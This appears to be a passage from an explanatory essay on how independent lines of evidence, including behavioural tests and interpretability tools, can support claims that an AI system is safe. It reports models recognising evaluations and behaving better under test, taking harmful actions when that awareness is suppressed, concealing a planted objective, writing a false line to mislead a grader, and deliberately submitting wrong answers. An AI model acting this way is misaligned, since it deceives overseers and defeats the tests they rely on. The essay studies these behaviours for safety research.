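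Monitoring therefore needs planned comparisons as well as voluntary reports. It also protects only later patients, so it is a poor substitute for testing when the first harm would be severe and irreversible.

### Does medicine need both kinds of evidence?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. A correlation means that the effect is more common when the supposed cause is present, and a mechanism is what connects the two. Chance, bias or a hidden common cause can produce a correlation. A treatment that acts through a real mechanism can still make no overall difference, or do harm, if it also acts by another route.

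Even in a randomised trial, correlation may not be enough to establish a cause. In 2000 the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici randomly divided into two groups the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier. Someone then prayed for one of the groups. Their hospital stays turned out to have been significantly shorter. Almost nobody concludes that prayer can shorten an illness that is already over. Without a plausible mechanism, chance is a much better explanation, for the same reason that the FDA wants stronger results for unlikely drugs.

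Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, criticised the thesis both as a description of how doctors establish causes and as advice to them. Doctors accepted aspirin and general anaesthesia without knowing the mechanisms, and reasoning from mechanisms has led them badly astray, as with the drugs in CAST. He also cites Benjamin Spock's advice that babies should sleep on their fronts to avoid choking on vomit. Front sleeping greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death. Howick still accepts arguments from mechanisms if the reasoning has no important gaps and takes account of other effects the treatment may have.

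Defenders of the thesis, including the philosopher Phyllis Illari, reply that scientists can have evidence of a mechanism without fully understanding it. In 1964 scientists could not trace the path from a cigarette to a tumour, but they knew that smoke reaches the lungs and contains chemicals that cause cancer in animals. On this view, Howick's examples show only that doctors can do without the details of a mechanism.

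This reply is right about smoking, but it makes the thesis much less demanding. Some of the thesis's defenders accept that several excellent trials can be evidence that some mechanism exists, because they leave no other good explanation for the result. In that case, a regulator with such trials does not need separate laboratory evidence, and the disagreement with Howick has little practical effect.

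The thesis is stronger when doctors apply a result to people unlike those in the trials. In the 1950s, hospitals gave premature babies the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which most adults tolerated well. In a study published in 1959, about 60 per cent of the babies who received it alone died, compared with about 19 per cent of those who received no antibiotic. Newborns' livers cannot yet clear the drug efficiently, so it builds up to poisonous levels. A doctor who knew this could have predicted the danger without knowing how chloramphenicol kills bacteria.

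## How separate lines of evidence combine, and when they fail together

In medicine, trials and knowledge of mechanisms complement each other because they usually go wrong for different reasons. Developers could try to justify trust in an AI system the same way, by combining several kinds of incomplete evidence. The combined evidence is weaker if all of it could be wrong at once.

### Why agreement between methods counts

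The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, called a result robust if several independent ways of measuring or deriving it agree. He compared this with a chain of reasoning, in which one mistaken step ruins the conclusion. If each step or argument has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then for m of them:

chance that a chain holds = (1 − p)ᵐ

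chance that every separate argument fails = pᵐ

An argument that depends on ten steps, each 95 per cent reliable, holds only about 60 per cent of the time, whereas three independent arguments that are each 80 per cent reliable all fail together 0.8 per cent of the time. A detailed mechanistic explanation is partly like the ten-step argument, because a mistake about one step can undermine every prediction that depends on it.

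The classic example of robustness is the measurement of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. In the early twentieth century some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, and the French physicist Jean Perrin answered them by collecting separate estimates of the number. He counted tiny grains of resin at different heights in water. The grains thin out with height, as air does up a mountain, at a rate that depends on their weight and on Avogadro's number. Other researchers counted the alpha particles that radium gave off and measured the volume of helium they turned into. A table that Perrin published in 1913 lists more than a dozen estimates, from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

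A mistake about the weight of resin grains could not affect a count of alpha particles, so if molecules did not exist, there would have been no reason to expect Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number to agree. If five worthless, independent methods were each equally likely to give a result in any of ten powers of ten, the chance of all five landing in the same one would be 1 in 10,000. Most of Perrin's estimates were too high, however, so their agreement was better evidence for the existence of molecules than for any exact value.

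### Choosing methods with opposite biases

Epidemiologists often cannot run a trial, as with smoking, so they have to compare several imperfect kinds of study. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set out rules for comparing them. Researchers should choose methods whose main biases have unrelated sources, and should state in advance which way each bias is likely to push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions. If one method tends to exaggerate an effect and another tends to hide it, but both find it, neither bias can explain the agreement.

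One example is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Studies mainly of people of European origin had found that breastfed children had a lower body mass index (BMI), but in countries such as Britain better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, which could account for the difference. In five poorer countries where better-off mothers were no more likely to breastfeed, breastfed children did not have a lower BMI. In Belarus, researchers randomly assigned more than 17,000 mothers to usual care or to a programme that encouraged breastfeeding. The programme greatly increased breastfeeding but made no difference to the children's BMI at six or eleven. It might also have led mothers to adopt other healthy habits, but those would have made the children slimmer, so they could not explain why the trial found no effect on BMI.

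Lawlor and colleagues also looked at outcomes that breastfeeding could not plausibly affect. In a British study, families who had breastfed were less likely to report pigeons getting into their homes, and this link was about as strong as the link with childhood obesity. Other differences between the families probably explained both. A comparison of siblings was too small to be informative, but the other lines of evidence all suggested that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on later BMI.

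Several analyses of the same data do not count as triangulation. If a survey did not record family income, five statistical methods applied to it could all give the same wrong answer. Even very different studies can share a bias. To test whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers can run trials of statins, which lower it, or study people born with variants of the gene *HMGCR*. But statins block the enzyme that this gene encodes, and the variants have a similar effect. If blocking the enzyme also affects the heart by another route, researchers using either method will wrongly attribute that effect to cholesterol.

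### When the evidence conflicts

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga accepts that Perrin's argument was convincing but argues that different methods usually give conflicting results. He says philosophers overlook this because they study famous successes.

Stegenga's main example is how influenza spreads. Many clinicians believed that it spread only by close contact, because staff rarely caught it from patients they had not cared for closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They cited mathematical models and the case of a grounded aircraft on which one passenger had infected many others. Health officials had to decide between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. A 2007 British guideline cited the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga points out that its writers had no agreed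 method for weighing such different kinds of evidence.

He also argues that independence is hard to establish. Scientists often calibrate a new instrument against an old one, which builds in some of the agreement they later observe. Similarly, a company that adjusts an automated grader until it agrees with human reviewers cannot treat that agreement as independent evidence. Methods can also agree on something false. Biologists who prepared bacteria for the electron microscope in several ways all saw structures they called mesosomes. Most biologists now think the preparation created these structures, although philosophers dispute what the episode shows about robustness.

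Stegenga concludes that when results conflict, appeals to robustness are "worse than useless". Spencer Phillips Hey replies in *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2015) that agreement between methods is still a valuable aim of research. Kuorikoski and Marchionni, in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, say that using several methods is worthwhile because it controls for the likely errors of each one. If so, a conflict can help researchers find an error or a difference they had overlooked.

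Lawlor and colleagues re-examined a comparison of studies of blood pressure and heart disease that supports this reply. Genetic studies found the largest benefit from lower blood pressure and drug trials the smallest. Known biases should have exaggerated the benefit in the trials, so they could not explain why the trials' estimate was the lowest. But the trials had lowered blood pressure for an average of less than five years, while people with favourable genes had lived with lower blood pressure all their lives, an average of about 55 years. Once the researchers allowed for duration, the results broadly agreed.

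Stegenga is right that no general formula turns conflicting results into a single verdict. This matters less for deciding whether to deploy an AI system than for judging a scientific theory, because a developer who finds one worrying result among several good ones can delay the release and investigate.

### Three safety tests and one shared failure

According to Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, philosophers who use Bayes' rule to explain the value of agreement have typically relied on statistical independence. In odds form, the rule is:

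odds after the results = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results if the system is safe, divided by their probability if it is dangerous. Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which passes a safe system 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time. Passing one test has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. If the tests are independent for both safe and dangerous systems, passing all three has a ratio of 9.5³, or about 857. If the developer initially put the chance of danger at 1 per cent, the odds in favour of safety rise from 99:1 to about 85,000:1.

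Now suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous systems recognise all three tests and behave well throughout. This is a shared failure, one cause that makes several lines of evidence wrong at the same time. To keep the pass rate for each test at 10 per cent, the tests must independently pass about 5.3 per cent of the remaining dangerous systems. The chance that a dangerous system passes all three is then:

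0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95³/0.0501, or about 17. The table shows the remaining risk after each test, starting from a 1 per cent chance of danger.

| Tests passed | Ratio if independent | Remaining risk | Ratio with shared failure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 1 in 940 | 9.5 | 1 in 940 |
| 2 | 90 | 1 in 8,900 | 17 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 857 | 1 in 85,000 | 17 | 1 in 1,700 |

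When the tests share a failure, the third test adds almost nothing. Nearly all dangerous systems that pass the first two do so because they recognise the tests, and they will recognise the third as well. More tests of the same kind can never raise the ratio above 20, because at least 5 per cent of dangerous systems will pass them all. If half of all dangerous systems could recognise the tests, the limit would be 2.

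To find the problem, a developer would have to run all three tests on the same systems and count how many dangerous ones passed all three. Checking each test separately would not reveal it, since each one still catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems.

### What a clean test record can show

The tests so far give only a pass or a fail, but many decisions depend on how often a system will fail. If it fails on a proportion p of uses, the chance that n independent trials reveal no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same calculation set an upper limit on how often Lenski's original bacteria could mutate to use citrate.

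After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For an AI assistant that people use ten million times a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. Its failure rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot show this. To establish that it fails less than once a day, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure and a reliable way to judge each response.

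In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

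Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, published the same year (1993). An observer who starts with almost no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Engineers can justify more confidence only if they had good reasons for it before testing. In one example, an engineer who saw a program run for 1,000 hours without failing could give it an even chance of running for a million more, but only because the engineer had thought a million failure-free hours 46 per cent likely at the start.

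A good record on earlier projects provides some of that initial confidence, but less than one might hope. Under the rule Littlewood and Strigini use, a company whose last ten systems all met their targets has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding with the next. Combining such a record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they did not expect it to give dramatically more. Fixing faults also improves reliability less over time, because the faults that cause frequent errors appear first. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier clean trials are weaker evidence about the repaired program. The same is true of an AI model retrained after a failure.

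### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers make hardware more reliable by installing several copies of a part that are unlikely to break at the same time. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers tried something similar by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

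John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Programmers can make similar mistakes even if they never speak to each other. Some inputs are also harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes it more likely that the others will fail on it too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say there is clear evidence that using several versions brings some improvement over using one. Calculations that assume independent failures overstate that improvement.

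Rare shared failures are also hard to find by testing. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so an engineer might conclude that the versions fail independently and judge the system to be hundreds of times more reliable than it is. A developer who uses several AI models to check one another faces the same difficulty, since models trained on similar text may fail on the same cases.

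Engineers can instead design systems that don't need such extreme reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that barred engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### When the trials no longer represent real use

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of the uses that matter. A test of ordinary questions puts no bound on how often a model will fail when it runs programs for hours by itself. If such work makes up 2 per cent of ten million daily uses and the tests leave it out, the model could pass every test and still fail on all 200,000 of those uses. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

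Attackers cause a similar problem, because they don't choose inputs at random. A harmful response to one prompt in a billion might never appear in testing, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly and share it.

The bound also does not hold if the system can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. They would have kept passing the laboratory test however often it was repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in some of the cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads.

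Volkswagen's engineers designed software to cheat on emissions tests. An AI model might instead learn during training to distinguish tests from real use, without anyone intending it, and some current models show signs of recognizing when they are being evaluated. A clean test record would then show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and more trials would only measure that behavior more precisely.

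### What internal evidence must add

Internal evidence can help most if it fails for different reasons than the behavioural tests do. It does not need to be very accurate. Suppose an internal check passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 30 per cent of dangerous ones, which makes it much weaker than any of the three tests. If it still passes only 30 per cent of the dangerous systems that recognise the tests, passing it reduces the remaining risk from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 5,000. A fourth behavioural test that failed in the same way as the first three would not reduce the risk, even if it were as accurate as they are. The internal check would not reduce it either if it passed every dangerous system that recognises the tests.

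A check that looks inside a model can still fail along with the behavioural tests if it depends on them. Suppose a researcher records activations only during those tests. If the model recognises the tests and behaves well, the computation that would produce the harm may never take place, so there may be nothing unusual to find. A probe trained on examples that the tests labelled safe or dangerous could also learn the tests' mistakes. To avoid these problems, the researcher could look for signs that the model recognises a test, or train the probe on models whose faults are known from another source.

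Developers can measure the overlap by running every check on known dangerous models and counting how many pass them all. The calculation that gave a remaining risk of 1 in 85,000 assumed that only one dangerous system in 1,000 passes all three checks. Under the 3/n bound, confirming this directly would require testing about 3,000 different dangerous models and finding that none passed all three. The models would also have to resemble the dangerous ones that might arise by accident. Few developers could build such a collection, so a claim of independence also has to be based on knowledge of how each check works and what could make it miss a dangerous model.

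## What partial evidence from inside a model adds before release

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but more than 80 per cent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's researchers used evidence from inside the model to investigate whether its good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's abilities, risks and test results, describes what they found.

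### A perfect score on recognised tests

In one scenario, the model is an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that it has been sharing confidential techniques with students. A scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance period without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, took harmful actions in about 11 per cent of the 100 scenarios.

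If Sonnet 4.5 behaved in tests as it does elsewhere, 100 trials without a failure would put its failure rate in such situations below about 3 per cent. Evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that inference. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

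Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of the awareness inside the model by comparing the finished version with one saved earlier in training. They used a sparse autoencoder and found features that had become more active on the scenarios but had hardly changed on ordinary documents. These features had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities".

They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. For every possible next token, they combined the two models' scores:

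amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, then setting α to 1 produces a score of 3. Responses generated from the amplified scores mentioned testing more often and sooner. In one scenario they mentioned testing although Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that the model can register a test without saying so.

### Weakening the model's recognition of tests

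This evidence did not establish that recognising a test changed what the model did, so the researchers needed an intervention. They chose 14 directions in the model's activation space that might represent test awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. To get one of these four, they recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The difference is a direction, v, that should represent fiction as opposed to reality.

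They then ran the scenarios again and pushed the model's activations, h, away from one of these directions at every token:

h′ = h − s·v

The number s sets the strength of the push. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The researchers chose strengths by trial and error and discarded garbled responses.

Pushing against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the original 100 scenarios. The effect on its behavior varied between directions and between sets of scenarios.

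| Scenarios | Normal responses that mention a test | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions with awareness weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misconduct (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9 per cent figure is the highest for any direction, and most of the others fell between 0 and 5 per cent. Real use seldom resembles a scenario built around temptation, so the figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave there. But Sonnet 4 had scored 11 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 zero, and weakening one direction undid most of that apparent improvement. The improvement on research sabotage was much more robust. Sonnet 4 had taken harmful actions in over 40 per cent of those scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in only a few per cent even with its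 awareness weakened.

### Whether the intervention caused the misconduct

A push strong enough to change a model's behaviour might do so simply by damaging the model. To check, the researchers pushed against ten randomly chosen features as hard as they had pushed against the other features. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered, but it is weaker for the four directions made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers had not adjusted these to the same size.

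A push may still damage the model's reasoning in particular cases. In the scenario about students, the model deleted the incriminating files after one push without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic notes that this is unusual for the model's natural misconduct, and that the push may have impaired its reasoning.

A direction might also combine awareness of tests with ethical restraint, in which case pushing against it would weaken both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the paired prompts contain nothing good or bad, but it cannot rule it out.

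The researchers also checked whether the features mattered when nobody intervened on them. They collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among those that did not mention a test, activity in the features predicted which were harmful slightly better than chance. Test awareness therefore probably affects the model's ordinary behaviour, but it explains little of the variation between responses.

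Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but said it did not understand the mechanism. Recognising a test might lead the model to hide bad intentions, or it might remind the model of its principles. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, which have very different implications for real use. The result still gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the score of zero and a rough idea of how far off it might be.

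Anthropic released the model and called for more realistic tests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also recognised a set of extreme scenarios as tests, the company declined to publish full results from them because it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

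### Finding a planted objective

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it never suspected a test, so the experiment's result can't be checked against a known answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) by giving a model a secret objective and asking other researchers to find it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired the objective. Its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the AI systems that score another model's responses during training. These included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.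 Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The original study found that the model also acted on biases it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

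The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their result supports internal evidence less clearly than is often assumed. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to get round the model's concealment. A person can search the training data for the invented paper without looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues also found that the model could reveal what it had been trained to conceal when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, because that training had mainly covered its role as an assistant.

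The audit was a fair test of whether investigators could uncover something hidden, but it was easier in one respect than a real case, because the documents about the Oxford paper described the model's flaw almost exactly. An objective that arose by accident might have no such description.

### Simple probes beat sparse autoencoders

Developers also want to detect particular dangers quickly and cheaply, for example by checking whether a user intends harm. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with this task. They compared them with linear probes, which give each activation a weight and add up the results:

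score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score above zero and harmless ones below. A probe can also take the features of a sparse autoencoder as inputs instead of raw activations. The researchers were especially interested in prompts unlike the training examples. One might expect features to help there, because a general feature for harmful intent should apply to new kinds of harm, whereas a probe on raw activations might learn accidental patterns in its examples.

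The sparse autoencoders did worse than the ordinary probes, which the researchers found were very effective and used little compute. A possible reason is that an autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activity perfectly and may lose information that the probe needs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion over many datasets, finding that adding autoencoders to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

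Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, replies that most such comparisons may understate the practical value of autoencoders because they use well-labelled data and test on examples much like those used in training. This is a reasonable criticism of some studies, but it does not fit the Google DeepMind experiment well, which was designed to test unfamiliar prompts.

Autoencoders remain useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for because, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples of what they detect. Without labelling any such examples beforehand, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the "fake or suspicious content" feature had grown more active in Sonnet 4.5.

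Once a danger is known, a fast detector can check for it continuously. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The second stage is important because even a classifier that raised a false alarm on only one token in a million would raise about 1,000 in every billion tokens. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds 20 per cent to the computation it monitors.

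### Turning activations into sentences

The most ambitious new method of 2026 describes a model's activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call it a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One reads a list of activations, h, and writes a few short paragraphs. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activations, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

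FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text left out 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

In principle, the two models could learn a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the model that writes the descriptions on ordinary summaries of text. They then tested the finished system by paraphrasing its descriptions or translating them into French. Neither change made the reconstructions much worse, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

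Anthropic used the method while assessing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They found some with the question in English but the answer still in the original language.

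The descriptions can also be false. Given a passage about Korean history, the system named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Descriptions of a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

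False claims about what the model has inferred or intends are much harder to catch than false claims about what the passage contains, because readers can check only the second kind against the text. A language model writes these descriptions, and it might add a plausible inference that the activations do not contain. The descriptions are best treated as how-possibly explanations until another method supports them.

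In one case from the Opus 4.6 assessment, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. They also contained words about deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the conflict rather than planned to mislead. The researchers then traced the model's features with a separate method, an attribution graph, which confirmed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the calculator's result but did not test their interpretation of the words about deception.

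### Measuring awareness that a model does not express

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of even one token referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

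The 5 per cent threshold is low because the measure flags a response if even one of 50 tokens tests positive. If one token in 1,000 falsely indicated awareness, the measure would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). As a check, the researchers applied it to 50 transcripts of real programming work. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is reassuring, but 50 transcripts are too few to establish a precise false-alarm rate.

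Better evidence comes from changing the conditions. The measure rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed them the other way. More realistic test prompts never raised it and often lowered it. The researchers conclude that the measure can compare evaluations, but that a result of 20 per cent does not mean the model recognises a fifth of its tests. The measure can also miss awareness, as it did in a blackmail scenario where it found less than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant sentences.

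The researchers also returned to the model with the planted objective, using AI agents as investigators. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not help. But agents that could search the text containing the invented Oxford documents usually found them almost immediately, and natural language autoencoders did not improve their results.

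The success without training data depended on which layer the researchers examined. They applied the method just before the model's middle layer, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they applied it two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions still mentioned individual biases but no longer named the objective. An investigator of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

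Compute is another limit. The system writes about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent that works for hours can easily produce more than that.

### When written reasoning leaves things out

Internal evidence matters more because models do not always write down the considerations behind their actions. Developers therefore cannot rely solely on reading a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

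The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, gives an example of what reading only a model's output can miss. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are stored sequences of instructions. It used one anyway and added a line to the program declaring that it had not. Its written output gave no reason for the line. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader. The false line alone is clear evidence of a problem, but the descriptions suggest why the model added it, which someone reading only the output would have to guess.

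Written reasoning can also conflict with what a model does. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. Some reasoning was hard to interpret because the models used words such as "watchers" and "marinade" far more than usual and in several senses.

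The same study shows that researchers can sometimes investigate test awareness without looking inside a model. Covert misconduct became more common when they removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. But this method works only if the model writes the remarks down.

OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The trend is not uniform, since Sonnet 5 mentions tests more often than its predecessors. Training methods probably also affect how hard monitoring is. If a grader penalises a model for admitting to a shortcut, the model may keep taking the shortcut but learn not to admit it. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI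 plans to make training AI models safer*.

### What developers require before release

No major developer requires a complete mechanistic explanation before releasing a model, and none could have met such a requirement. Their rules instead require evidence that the risks are low enough, increasingly in the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used them.

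OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Evidence from inside a model could help measure this recognition, but the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

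OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. OpenAI evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and uses several layers of protection in case one fails. This approach can work even when much about the model's mechanisms is unknown, provided that the layers do not all fail for the same reason.

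Anthropic sets out its argument as a series of claims, each with a rough probability. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in its models. Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately adversarial training make it somewhat unlikely.
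- The particular training processes used make it somewhat unlikely.
- The assessment of the current models makes it unlikely.

Together, the four claims support the conclusion more strongly than any one of them does alone, but they are not fully independent. Anthropic assessed its earlier models with many of the same kinds of test, so evaluation awareness could make both the record of earlier models and the current assessment look better than they should. The report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

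Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, it kept the estimate at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Its Sonnet 4.5 card had recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of assessment before release. This would make internal evidence a routine part of the argument while requiring much less than a full explanation.

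### European law and outside assessors

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act separately requires them to document details such as a model's training methods and main design choices. A company can do all of this without knowing how the trained network produces its answers.

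Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and justify their decisions in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code does not require a complete mechanistic explanation either. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices match the code and California's law on frontier AI.

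Some outside assessors ask for more than good test results. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to show four things about attempts by a model to subvert its developers' control:

- Training did not reward them.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards them.
- None occurred while employees were using the model.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind them.

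The last of these is a claim about the model's reasoning as well as its behaviour. Apollo Research wants that reasoning to remain readable, and if it does, the written reasoning might be enough to support the claim. But if a model can plan without writing the plan down, a developer would need internal evidence too.

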